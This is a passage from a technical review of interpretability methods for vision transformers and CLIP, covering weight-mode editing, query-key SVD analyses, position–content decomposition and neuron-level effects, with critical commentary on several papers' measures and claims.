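| Modes removed, chosen with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing random modes made the model slightly worse, so the gain of almost 23 points in the worst group came from the choice of modes. At least for backgrounds, the labels identify modes that affect the model's answers. Because the edit changes the weights, it also changes what later layers receive, while averaging out direct contributions does not.

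The advantage over removing whole heads is less certain. Gandelsman and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 73% after removing heads, which is higher than SITH's result. Gentile and colleagues recomputed that figure by setting the heads' outputs to zero, and their lead of 2.6 points applies only to the recomputed figure. They don't report how the edited model performs on other tasks, such as recognising scenes, which depends on backgrounds.

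An attempt to make CLIP safer had little effect. GPT-5-mini rated every mode's concepts for unsafe content such as violence, hate and sexual material. Modes scoring 4 or 5 got a gain of 0, and those scoring 3 got a gain of −1, which reverses what they write. The test used ViSU, a dataset of matched safe and unsafe pairs of images and captions. The model searched a pool of safe and unsafe items and was supposed to return the safe match even for an unsafe query. The figures show how often the match was among the top ten results:

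| | Safe text query | Safe image query | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 75.1% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| SITH edit | 74.5% | 77.3% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, did 17 to 22 points better on unsafe queries. The comparison isn't exact because Safe-CLIP started from OpenAI's CLIP instead of OpenCLIP, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Gentile and colleagues point out that their edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the unedited model does too.

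The edit has two likely weaknesses. It doesn't change CLIP's text encoder, so an unsafe caption still produces the same vector. It also sets a mode's gain to −1 regardless of its original strength. This reverses the mode, but makes one with a gain of 0.2 five times as strong and one with a gain of 5 only a fifth as strong.

For classification, Gentile and colleagues adjusted all the gains slightly. They used COMP to break the class names into more basic concepts, such as colours and habitats, and excluded the class names themselves from the results. A mode's relevance $R$ is the sum of its concept weights, each multiplied by that concept's highest similarity to any of the task's concepts. The new gain is

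$$\sigma_k' = \max(0.8,\; R(v_k) + \tau)\;\sigma_k$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that makes relevant modes stronger and irrelevant ones weaker, by at most a fifth. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft. Random scaling factors lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The gains all go in the right direction, but they are small enough for the choice of $\tau$ to matter, and the supplement doesn't explain how the researchers chose it.

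*CLIP-SVD* instead learns the gains through training. To adapt CLIP to new domains, it tunes only the singular values of the weight matrices, or 0.04% of the model's parameters. Unlike SITH, it doesn't start from a description of what each mode means.

### What fine-tuning changes

Gentile and colleagues also used SITH to study how a model adapts to a new task. They fine-tuned the value and output weights of the last four layers for ten epochs on images of flowers, pets or birds. They did this both in full and with LoRA, which restricts the weight change to a low-rank matrix, and compared each head's modes before and after fine-tuning.

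The comparison pairs each old write direction with a new one, starting with the closest match and using each direction only once. A pair counts in proportion to its gains:

$$s_n = \big|v_n^{\text{old}} \cdot v_n^{\text{new}}\big|\;\sigma_n^{\text{old}}\sigma_n^{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{Sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n \big(\sigma_n^{\text{old}}\sigma_n^{\text{new}}\big)^2}}$$

The index $n$ runs over the matched pairs in the numerator and over the modes, in order of gain, in the denominator. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of directions coincide. The similarity stayed high for every dataset and both kinds of training, so the modes barely rotated.

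Strong modes dominate this measure. If a head had two modes with gains of 10 and 1, and the weaker one turned to a completely new direction, the similarity would still be above 0.999. When the modes keep their order, the gains cancel between numerator and denominator, so a high similarity shows only that the directions persisted. This is not enough to support Gentile and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing features. Some stability was also to be expected because the training was short and left the other weights fixed.

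They then decomposed the weight change, $\Delta W = W_{VO}^{\text{new}} - W_{VO}^{\text{old}}$, where $W_{VO} = W_V W_O$, and labelled its write directions with COMP. After training on flowers, the strongest directions were labelled with concepts such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". Training on pets gave "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and training on birds gave "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". In every case, GPT-5-mini judged most of the directions relevant to the task.

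The examples are specific enough to suggest that the weight change carries information about the task. The percentages are harder to interpret because a single relevant concept was enough for a "yes", and the prompts defined relevance broadly. Any plant or natural environment counted as relevant to flowers, and any animal counted as relevant to pets. Gentile and colleagues don't report how many of the original model's modes would have passed the same test.

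## Query-key matrices: why one patch attends to another

A head can only pass on information from the patches it attends to, and its query-key matrix largely determines which patches those are. With $u_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $v_k$ now standing for the modes of $W_Q W_K^\top$, and leaving biases aside, the attention score before division by 8 is

$$\hat{x}_i\, W_Q W_K^\top \hat{x}_j^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(\hat{x}_i u_k)(\hat{x}_j v_k)$$

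Each mode is one kind of match between a query patch and a key patch, and $\sigma_k$ sets how much that match contributes to the attention score. If a query patch's vector points exactly along $u_3$, its scores depend only on the other patches' components along $v_3$. Patches with no component along $v_3$ score zero, though softmax still gives them some attention.

Researchers have often described attention in vision transformers as grouping, in which a patch attends to patches that resemble it, so the parts of an object pool their information. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) asked whether attention also performs what they call contextualisation, in which a patch collects information from things unlike itself, such as the background or another object. The idea came partly from the finding in neuroscience that a neuron's response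 to one spot in an image depends on what surrounds that spot.

### The angle between a mode's two vectors

The two vectors of a mode lie in the same 768-dimensional space, so they can be compared. Since both have length one, their cosine similarity is the dot product $u_k^\top v_k$.

When the cosine is near 1, the mode's term is roughly $\sigma_k(\hat{x}_i u_k)(\hat{x}_j u_k)$, which is large when both patches have a lot of the same feature, so a patch attends to patches like itself. When the cosine is near 0, the two features are unrelated, as when patches of grass attend to patches of sheep. When it is near −1, a patch scores highest with its opposites and lowest with patches like itself. Flipping the signs of both vectors leaves the cosine unchanged, so it avoids the sign problem that affects labels for write directions.

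Pan and colleagues averaged the cosines of a head's modes, weighting each by its singular value. Because the trace of $u_k v_k^\top$ equals $u_k^\top v_k$, the average has a simple form:

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k^\top v_k}{\sum_k \sigma_k} = \frac{\text{tr}(W_Q W_K^\top)}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

The trace is also the average score that a random vector gets with itself, if its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted cosine therefore measures how strongly a head matches a vector with itself, relative to the head's overall strength. An average of zero could mean that every mode links unrelated features, or that half the modes link similar features and the other half link opposite ones.

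For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine falls between about −0.07 and 0.07 in 95% of cases. A cosine of 0.3 is far outside this range, even though it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. The weighting assumes modes with large singular values matter most, which is true only if patches point along them. *SVD-Attention* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study which modes real inputs use.

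### Where attention goes in odd-one-out images

Before turning to the weights, Pan and colleagues looked at ordinary attention maps on the Odd-One-Out dataset, whose 2,001 images each show a group of similar objects and one that differs. In each image, they picked one patch on the odd object and one on the group, then measured how much of each patch's attention went to the odd object, the group and the background.

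They repeated this for every head and layer of 16 models from six families. Three of the families were the original ViT, CLIP, and DeiT, which learns from labels and a teacher network. The other three learn without labels. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, SimMIM fills in the pixels of hidden patches, and I-JEPA predicts internal representations of hidden regions.

In most of the models, same-object attention dominated in early layers, then attention shifted towards the background and the other kind of object in deeper layers. SimMIM showed the reverse, with more same-object attention in later layers, but this pattern disappeared after fine-tuning for classification.

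"Same object" is a loose name, since attention from a patch on one of the similar objects to any of the others also counts. The measure also isn't adjusted for area. Suppose the odd object covers 5% of an image, and a head in an early layer gives it 40% of its attention while a head in a late layer gives it 10%. The attention may just be more spread out in the late layer, and 10% is still twice what an even spread would give. A head in an early layer that attends only to adjacent patches will get a high same-object score whatever those patches show, because the chosen patch usually lies well inside its object.

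### How the cosines change with depth

The weighted cosine depends only on the weights, so the size and placement of objects can't distort it. Pan and colleagues found much the same pattern with this measure. Its values were high in early layers and lower in deeper ones, and in some models the average reached zero in the middle layers.

In the pre-trained SimMIM, the DINO and DeiT models and the huge ViTs, the cosine rose again in the last few layers. These detailed results contradict a line in the paper's introduction, which describes the late layers as attending more to dissimilar tokens. Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers reflect the training objective most directly. Reconstructing hidden patches requires consistency between patches, whereas classification benefits from evidence gathered across a scene.

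The best support for this is that fine-tuning SimMIM for classification removed the late rise. The explanation fits other models less well. The encoder of I-JEPA shows no late rise despite its self-supervised training, although the cosines are high throughout its predictor, a second transformer that makes the predictions. DeiT learns from labels, and the explanation doesn't account for the difference between the huge ViTs and smaller ones.

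Even unrelated patches resemble each other to some extent. When Pan and colleagues compared the central patches of different ImageNet images, the average cosine was positive in every model. Subtracting this baseline from the modes' cosines weakened the preference for similar patches but did not remove the decline with depth.

They left biases out of the analysis, so the cosines don't reflect the query bias's preference for certain patches.

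### What the modes connect

To see what a mode responds to, Pan and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation images for those where it produced the largest score. They then coloured each patch by its coordinates on $u_k$ and $v_k$. In early layers, the modes mostly picked out colours and textures, and sometimes positions. Later modes picked out parts of objects or whole objects, as in these examples from a DINO ViT-B/16:

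| Layer, head and mode | Patches that attend | Patches they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | an animal's face | its eyes, nose and mouth |
| 7, 7, 9 | lower part of a car | upper part and wheels |
| 8, 9, 2 | a fish or other object in someone's hand | the person |
| 10, 10, 1 | background | food |

Information flows from the right-hand column to the middle one. Pan and colleagues suggest that attending to the person might add an attribute such as "being held" to the fish. The query-key matrix can't confirm this, because what the fish patches receive depends on the value-output matrix, which Pan and colleagues didn't examine. The examples are also a small selection from 9,216 modes, each illustrated with the images that excite it most, so they don't show how these modes behave on ordinary images.

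A more systematic test used ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. For every mode, Pan and colleagues took the five images with the largest scores and found the object that responded most strongly to each of the mode's two singular vectors, adjusting for the object's area. The two vectors were more likely to pick the same object in early layers than in late ones, though the models varied considerably. The adjustment avoids the area problem of the attention maps, but the result still relies on only the highest-scoring images.

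*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds the query-key subspaces in which particular features interact in language models. It uses contrasts in data instead of an SVD of the weights.

### Grouping beyond the early layers

If late layers attend less to the same object, does the model lose track of which patches belong together? The evidence from other models suggests that it doesn't, at least not right away. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. In row notation, their best probe has the form

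$$\text{sigmoid}\big(x\, P S P^\top y^\top + b\big)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two patch vectors, $P$ is a thin learned matrix and $S$ is diagonal with entries of 1 or −1. Apart from the sigmoid and the constant $b$, this is a query-key score. The matrix in the middle is symmetric, so its modes can have only cosines of 1 or −1 (setting aside ties between singular values).

The table shows the probe's accuracy on ADE20K and how far through the network it peaked. Always answering "different object" would have been right 72.6% of the time:

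| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 78% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 39% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 65% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 13% |

MAE and SimMIM both learn by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, yet MAE's vectors contain little of this information. Reconstruction alone is therefore less likely to explain SimMIM's late preference for similar patches, since similar patches need not belong to the same object.

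The kind of grouping also changes with depth. Li and colleagues built a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance. In the middle layers it separated the individual objects, and in the late layers it treated all the red cars alike.

The link between this information and attention is weak. In two middle layers, the probe's same-object scores had correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 with the attention weights, so they account for only about 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues point out that attention serves many other purposes.

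They also intervened on layer 18 by shuffling the part of each patch vector that the probe reads. With the segmentation heads retrained, accuracy at separating individual objects (mean intersection over union) fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The model's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The model therefore uses something in that subspace, but shuffling also displaces any other information stored there. The experiment doesn't show that the effect comes from changes in attention.

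Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal is mostly local. The chance that a probe assigns two patches of one object to the same object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, then levels off above zero. The signal is weaker for large objects and separates objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. It may therefore partly reflect which patches are close together and look alike, rather than which belong to the same object.

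### Splitting a token into position and content

A patch may attend to its neighbour because the two look similar or because they are close together. A patch vector contains information about both appearance and position, so neither the attention map nor the cosine shows which one caused the attention.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) separated the two in language models by splitting each token vector into an overall mean, a mean for its position, a mean for its text and a remainder. In GPT-2, attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from matches between positions, while attention to identical tokens came from matches between the non-positional parts.

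Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, adapted this approach to images and combined it with SVD. Their method, BFD, has five steps:

1. Run the model on many images and record each patch's vector at a given layer.
2. Average over all images and positions to get the global mean $\mu$.
3. Average over images at each position $i$ and subtract $\mu$ to get the position factor $p_i$.
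4. Subtract both from the patch's vector. What remains is the content factor $c_i$, the only part that changes from image to image.
5. Decompose each head's query-key matrix and project all three parts onto its singular vectors.

With $x_i = \mu + p_i + c_i$, every score expands into nine pairs of factors. LayerNorm and biases are left out here, as they are in the paper's formulas:

$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{a \,\in\, \{\mu,\, p_i,\, c_i\}} \;\; \sum_{b \,\in\, \{\mu,\, p_j,\, c_j\}} \; \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(a\, u_k)(b\, v_k)$$

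The corresponding formula in the paper has a single sum over factors, which pairs position only with position and content only with content. Doshi and colleagues present it as a complete reconstruction, but it leaves out the six mixed pairs. The error seems to be only in the notation, because their analysis includes the mixed pairs.

### A small example

Take the toy head from earlier, without its unused third axis, so that its query-key matrix is $6\,e_1 e_2^\top + 1\,e_2 e_1^\top$. There are two images, each with a left and a right patch:

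| | Left patch | Right patch |
|---|---|---|
| First image | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Second image | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |

The global mean is (1, 0). The left patches average (2, 0) and the right patches average (0, 0), so the position factors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In the first image, the content factors are (0, 2) on the left and (0, 1) on the right. In the second image, they are (0, −2) and (0, −1).

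When the left patch of the first image is the query and the right patch is the key, the score is 6 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 0 = 12. The nine pairs contribute as follows:

| Query factor | Key: global mean | Key: position | Key: content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Content | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The entries add up to 12. The diagonal, which is all that the printed formula includes, adds up to 0.

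To compare the pairs over a whole dataset, Doshi and colleagues use squared contributions, which they call energy. Summed over all query and key patches in an image, the energy of mode $k$ for query factor $a$ and key factor $b$ is

$$E_k^{ab} = \sigma_k^2\, \Big(\sum_i (a_i u_k)^2\Big)\Big(\sum_j (b_j v_k)^2\Big)$$

Squaring is needed because a product of position and content averages to zero over the dataset for any head. In the example, the pair with content in the query and position in the key contributes −2 in the first image and 2 in the second. However, the squares don't add up to the score. The 2 and −2 in the bottom row of the table cancel in the score, but each has an energy of 4.

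Doshi and colleagues then average pairs that differ only in which factor belongs to the query, which reduces the nine pairs to six. For example, "content–position" covers both a content query with a position key and the reverse.

### What BFD found in two models

Doshi and colleagues applied BFD to 5,000 ImageNet validation images in two models of the same width and depth, a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2-B/14. The DINOv2 model also has four register tokens, which, like CLS, correspond to no image patch.

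In both models, most of the energy was in content–content pairs, followed by content–position pairs, and content dominated most clearly in deeper layers. DINOv2 had more content–position energy than the supervised model in every layer. Some of its position–position modes ran left to right or top to bottom across the image, regardless of the image's content. In content–position modes, one side responded to a kind of object part and the other to a region of the image.

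DINOv2 also spread its energy over more modes. A standard way to summarise how many modes matter is the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which is 64 if a head's 64 singular values are all equal and close to 1 if the first one dominates. The toy head has a stable rank of 37/36, or about 1.03. DINOv2's heads had higher stable ranks than the supervised model's at every depth. Their weaker modes also carried a growing share of the content energy in later layers, whereas in the supervised model a few strong modes carried most of it.

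DINOv2 and the supervised model differed most in their position factors. Doshi and colleagues plotted the position factors of all patches in a layer along their first three principal components. In DINOv2, the points formed a gently curved sheet at every depth, with neighbouring patches next to each other, so the layout of the image was still visible. In the supervised model, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

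The supervised model retained some position information despite the collapse. In the deepest layers of both models, a linear probe could identify a patch's exact place in the grid about 20% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for guessing. DINOv2's advantage on this test was in the middle layers, 5 to 8. A principal component plot shows only the directions with the most variation, so position information can persist in directions that the plot leaves out.

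Doshi and colleagues also measured how much the content factors changed from layer to layer. DINOv2's content changed steadily, while early and late content in the supervised model remained highly correlated. They argue that keeping the spatial layout while developing the content makes DINOv2 better at recognising overall shapes. This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure shape recognition, so they can't establish the cause.

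The results on alignment are harder to use. In the main text, Doshi and colleagues write that the query and key vectors of the supervised model's modes are highly aligned, which they describe as nearly symmetric, and that DINOv2 has lower alignment. The corresponding figure caption says that in both models the vectors go from highly aligned in early layers to nearly orthogonal in deep ones, and that the supervised model has negative cosines. These descriptions can be reconciled if "high alignment" ignores the sign, since a mode with $v_k = -u_k$ also gives a symmetric matrix. But the sign determines whether a mode increases or decreases attention between similar patches. The decline with depth in the caption agrees with Pan and colleagues, but the comparison between the two models remains unclear.

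### Energy that never reaches the attention map

BFD measures energy before softmax, and the softmax output doesn't change when a term adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. Terms whose key factor is the global mean do this. In the toy example, the pair with content in the query and the global mean in the key adds 2 to both the left patch's score with the right patch and its score with itself. Three of the nine pairs have the global mean as their key factor, so they don't affect attention.

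The reverse pair, with the global mean in the query and content in the key, does affect attention because it favours certain patches for every query. Averaging the two directions into one "global mean–content" energy therefore combines a term that affects attention with one that has no effect on it.

Part of the content energy cancels too. If a whole image is bright, its patches may share a content component, which raises every key's score equally. In the first toy image, the two patches have content coordinates of 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The total squared content on the key side is 2² + 1² = 5, and the shared part accounts for 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 of it. So 90% of this energy has no influence on which patch gets the attention.

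Song and Zhong's four-part split would separate this shared component as the image mean, but BFD leaves it in the content factor. Until someone measures how large it is in a real vision transformer, finding that content dominates the energy does not show that content determines attention. Subtracting each query's average score over all keys before computing the energy would remove everything that cancels in the softmax.

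### Position that remains in the content

Doshi and colleagues tested whether the method separates position from content by training linear probes to predict a patch's position from its content factor alone. The probes did no better than chance, which the researchers take as evidence that the separation is clean.

The result was almost guaranteed, because subtracting the position means leaves the content with an average of zero at every position. When a linear classifier is trained on equally many examples of each position, equal averages make the gradient of the loss zero when all the weights are zero. The loss is convex, so zero weights are the best solution, and a probe with zero weights can only guess. Doshi and colleagues also scored the probes on the tokens they had trained them on, so they didn't test whether position means from one set of images remove position information from another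 set.

Other information can survive the subtraction. In the toy example, the content is 2 or −2 on the left and 1 or −1 on the right. The averages are all zero, but the absolute value still distinguishes left from right every time. A linear probe can't make this distinction, but an attention score multiplies one token vector by another, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their task, where quadratic probes detected same-object information far better than linear ones.

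Nearby patches tend to look alike, so a head that matches similar content will often attend to close neighbours. BFD will count its energy as content–content even though its attention map looks local. The position part also includes some content. Photographs often have sky at the top and the subject in the middle, so the average vector at a position includes the typical content of ImageNet photographs there. In BFD, "position" is best read as what stays the same at a given place across the dataset, and "content" as what varies there.

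### How specialised are the modes?

Doshi and colleagues plotted each model's 9,216 modes in a triangle whose corners represent the global mean, position and content. Most modes lay near a corner, clustering somewhat more tightly in DINOv2. The researchers concluded that modes and heads specialise in particular kinds of interaction.

The way the calculation counts mixed pairs complicates this conclusion. Each mixed pair counts towards both of its factors, so a mode that only links content with position lands halfway along an edge of the triangle and looks mixed, even though it has a single function. A mode that matches content with content half the time and position with position the other half lands at the same point.

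The scaling is a larger problem. According to the appendix, a mode's energy for each kind of pair is divided by the total for that kind over all the modes in the head. Suppose a head has 1,000 units of content–content energy and 10 units of position–position energy. A mode with 1% of the first and 10% of the second has 10 units of content energy and 1 of position energy. If the triangle uses the scaled figures, as the appendix indicates, this mode appears close to the position corner although it has ten times as much content energy. Its place in the triangle shows how it differs from the other modes in its head, but is a poor guide to what it mostly does.

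The comparison of content and position energy by layer must use a different normalisation, because the same scaling would give every kind of pair the same total. Doshi and colleagues don't specify that normalisation. They also don't compare the modes with random directions in the same subspaces, which would show how much specialisation to expect by chance.

### Training data, objective and causation

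The two models differ in their training images, patch size and register tokens, as well as in whether they learned with labels. Any of these could contribute to the differences that Doshi and colleagues attribute to labels. In the layer ablations of Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, DINO, which learns from ImageNet without labels, behaved like the supervised ImageNet models and unlike DINOv2. Running BFD on DINO would be a simple way to separate the effect of labels from that of the other factors.

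Another, more specific possibility is that the grid is preserved because DINOv2 trains on hidden patches. Unlike a classification loss applied only to the CLS token, this training favors patch tokens that encode their positions. If this is the cause, a self-supervised model trained only on whole-image vectors might lose the grid.

Pan and colleagues and Doshi and colleagues measured which matches contribute to the scores, but neither group removed a mode or a pair of factors from a running model. A large contribution can still be redundant if other heads supply the same information. The direct test of the claim about shape would be to delete the content–position terms from DINOv2's scores, let softmax and the later layers run as usual, and check whether this harms shape recognition more than deleting other terms of equal energy.

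## MLP layers: neurons, neuron-head pairs and learned replacements

An MLP layer doesn't reduce to a factored matrix as an attention head does, because GELU comes between its two weight matrices:

$$m_i = \text{GELU}(\hat{x}_i W_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

GELU multiplies each number $h$ by $\Phi(h)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $h$. Ignoring biases, the layer effectively applies the matrix $W_{\text{in}}\, G_i\, W_{\text{out}}$ to token $i$, where $G_i$ is a diagonal matrix with one gate per neuron, close to 1 for strongly positive inputs and close to 0 for strongly negative ones. Because the gates vary between tokens, so does the effective matrix.

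Two neurons are enough to show how misleading the plain product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ can be. Suppose the first axis of a two-dimensional residual stream represents brightness, with positive values for bright patches and negative values for dark ones. Neuron A reads brightness with weight 1 and neuron B reads it with weight −1. Both write 1 along the second axis:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

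A bright patch at (2, 0) switches on A, and a dark patch at (−2, 0) switches on B. If the gates are exactly 0 or 1, the layer outputs (0, 2) for both patches, so it measures how far a patch is from mid-grey. With real GELU, the 2 becomes 1.91. The effective matrix's top-right entry is 1 for the bright patch and −1 for the dark one. The plain product is zero, which would suggest that the layer does nothing.

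$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ each have an SVD of their own, which researchers have studied in language models, but neither captures what the gates do.

### Following a neuron through later heads

One part of the layer does stay fixed. If $p_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $i$ after GELU, and $w_n$ is row $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, then

$$m_i = \sum_n p_{i,n}\, w_n + b_{\text{out}}$$

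The image determines how much of its output vector $w_n$ a neuron adds, but not the direction of $w_n$. The algebra used for a head's write direction therefore also applies to $w_n$.

In CLIP, the MLPs' direct contributions matter little, so Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed each neuron's output one step further, through the attention heads of later layers. The neuron first adds $p_{i,n} w_n$ to token $i$. Each later head carries this to the image vector as part of its own direct contribution, multiplying it by the attention weight $A_{\text{CLS},i}$ and the matrices $W_V W_O \tilde{P}$. Adding up all tokens and all later heads gives the neuron's second-order effect:

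$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell' > \ell}\sum_{h} \Big(\sum_i A^{\ell',h}_{\text{CLS},i}\; p_{i,n}\Big)\; w_n\, W_V^{\ell',h} W_O^{\ell',h}\, \tilde{P}$$

The bracketed term is a single number that depends on the image. The vector after it depends only on the weights, except that LayerNorm's divisors change its length.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on one patch and 0 elsewhere, and two later heads turn its output vector into (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one image, the CLS token gives that patch 50% of its attention in the first head and 10% in the second, so the neuron's effect is (2, 0.4). In another image, the percentages are reversed and the effect is (0.4, 2). The effect changes direction because the heads attend differently.

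Gandelsman and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Counting layers from 0, a neuron in layer 9 can act through the 24 heads of layers 10 and 11, so its second-order effect could vary in up to 24 dimensions. They took the main direction of each neuron's largest effects and replaced every effect with a multiple of that direction plus a constant. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, even when they did this for all the neurons in a layer at once. They call the effects approximately rank one, though in layer 9 the first principal component explained only 48.2% of the variance. Much of the remaining variance evidently doesn't matter for choosing among ImageNet classes.

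The effects are also sparse. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing a neuron's effect with its average substantially lowered accuracy when done on the 100 images, out of about 5,000, where the effect was largest, but left accuracy almost unchanged when done on all the other images.

Layers 8 to 10, just before the heads with the largest direct contributions, mattered most. Averaging out the second-order effects of layer 9 reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Averaging out the same neurons' activations in the running model reduced it only to 52.3%, even though this removes all their effects. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. Later components can't do this when terms are subtracted from the final sum, so the 29.6% measures how much of the image vector travels along these routes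 and overstates how badly the model would do without the neurons. In the larger ViT-L/14, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

Because each neuron's main direction lies in CLIP's shared space, a sparse coding algorithm can describe it with text. One neuron in layer 9 was described as "snowy" and "frost", and another as "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". Mixed lists like the second one are common because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Accuracy approached its original level only with 128 terms per neuron.

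Gandelsman and colleagues used these mixtures to attack CLIP. To make it misclassify a dog as a deer, they collected words from the neurons that best separate the two classes, had a language model write captions combining those words with "dog", and generated images from the captions. On average, 22.7 out of 100 images fooled the classifier, compared with 3.3 when they chose words similar to the class difference. For four other pairs of classes, the attack succeeded 5 to 8 times in 100. Attacks using random neurons almost never succeeded, so the descriptions capture some of the concepts the model confuses.

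The neurons were also useful for segmentation. Averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons closest to a class name labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for summing the heads' direct contributions at each position.

The formula holds attention fixed and includes only a neuron's effects through later heads, so $\phi_n$ omits any effect the neuron has by changing where a later head attends or by feeding a later MLP.

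### Splitting by neuron and head

In the two-head example, the neuron's total effect changed direction, but the part passing through each head always stayed on one line. Bu and Gandelsman split neurons' effects by head in this way in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025). They studied CLIP's ResNet variant, a convolutional network that ends in a single attention layer called attention pooling. This layer's only query is the average of all image positions, and its output is the image vector.

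Nothing but a position embedding comes between the last convolutional neurons and the heads, so each neuron is simply one coordinate of the token vectors. With $z_{i,n}$ for neuron $n$'s value at position $i$, its contribution through head $h$ is

$$r^{n,h} = \Big(\sum_i A^h_i\, z_{i,n}\Big)\, \big(W_V^h W_O^h\big)_{\text{row } n}$$

Bu and Gandelsman replaced contributions with their main directions in a model called RN50x16, which has 48 heads in its pooling layer:

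| Replacement | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% |

The second row follows from the formula, because a pair's contribution is always a number times one fixed row, but the paper presents it as an empirical finding. The 66.9% is more informative because it shows that the 48 heads send a neuron's output in directions that differ enough to affect classification.

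Keeping a fixed 20% of the neuron-head pairs and averaging out the rest reduced accuracy by only about 5%. Accuracy was nearly 38 percentage points higher with the top 10% of pairs than with the top 10% of neurons. Any finer split would give part of this advantage, because selecting pairs allows every selection possible with whole neurons and many more.

Some neuron-head pairs represent a narrower concept than the neuron alone. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its path through head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing. The pair's text description includes "butterfly" but contains no words about clothing, so the researchers identified the narrower meaning from images. Other pairs still mix unrelated concepts. Combining neuron and head maps improved segmentation on PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday scenes, from 22.8% to 26.2% mean intersection over union, but the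 best comparable method for CLIP's vision transformers reached 40.1%.

The same algebra applies to vision transformers. For every neuron and every later head, $w_n W_V W_O \tilde{P}$ is one fixed vector, so each pair again has one direction. Layer 9 of ViT-B/32 has 3,072 × 24 = 73,728 such pairs. They explain less of the output than in the ResNet, where the pairs add up to the whole image vector apart from constants, because a transformer's heads also read contributions from other heads and the original patches in the residual stream. Splitting each neuron's contribution by head may also help less, since one direction per neuron already preserves accuracy in CLIP's transformers. The 20% figure comes only from ResNets.

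### Sparse autoencoders and how many features they need

If neurons mix concepts, a researcher can try to learn better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector from inside the model and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions, called features, with most of the coefficients at zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big((x - b)\,W_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x \approx z\,W_{\text{dec}} + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Other versions instead penalize the size of the coefficients in the training loss. There are many more features than coordinates in the vector, with 49,152 features for 768 coordinates in the SAEs that *Prisma* provides for CLIP and DINO.

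These SAEs were much less sparse than the ones for language. In CLIP ViT-B/32 they needed 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small at a similar reconstruction quality. In the published tables, one SAE for layer 4 used an average of 2,068 features per token to explain 98% of the variance. Since 768 coordinates already specify the vector exactly, this description is no shorter than the original.

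*Prisma* offers four possible reasons:

- Images may contain denser information than text.
- CLIP has only about 50 tokens per image, while GPT-2 can have 1,024, so each patch may have to carry more.
- The CLS token and the patches have different statistics and may need different levels of sparsity.
- The training methods come from language and may not suit images.

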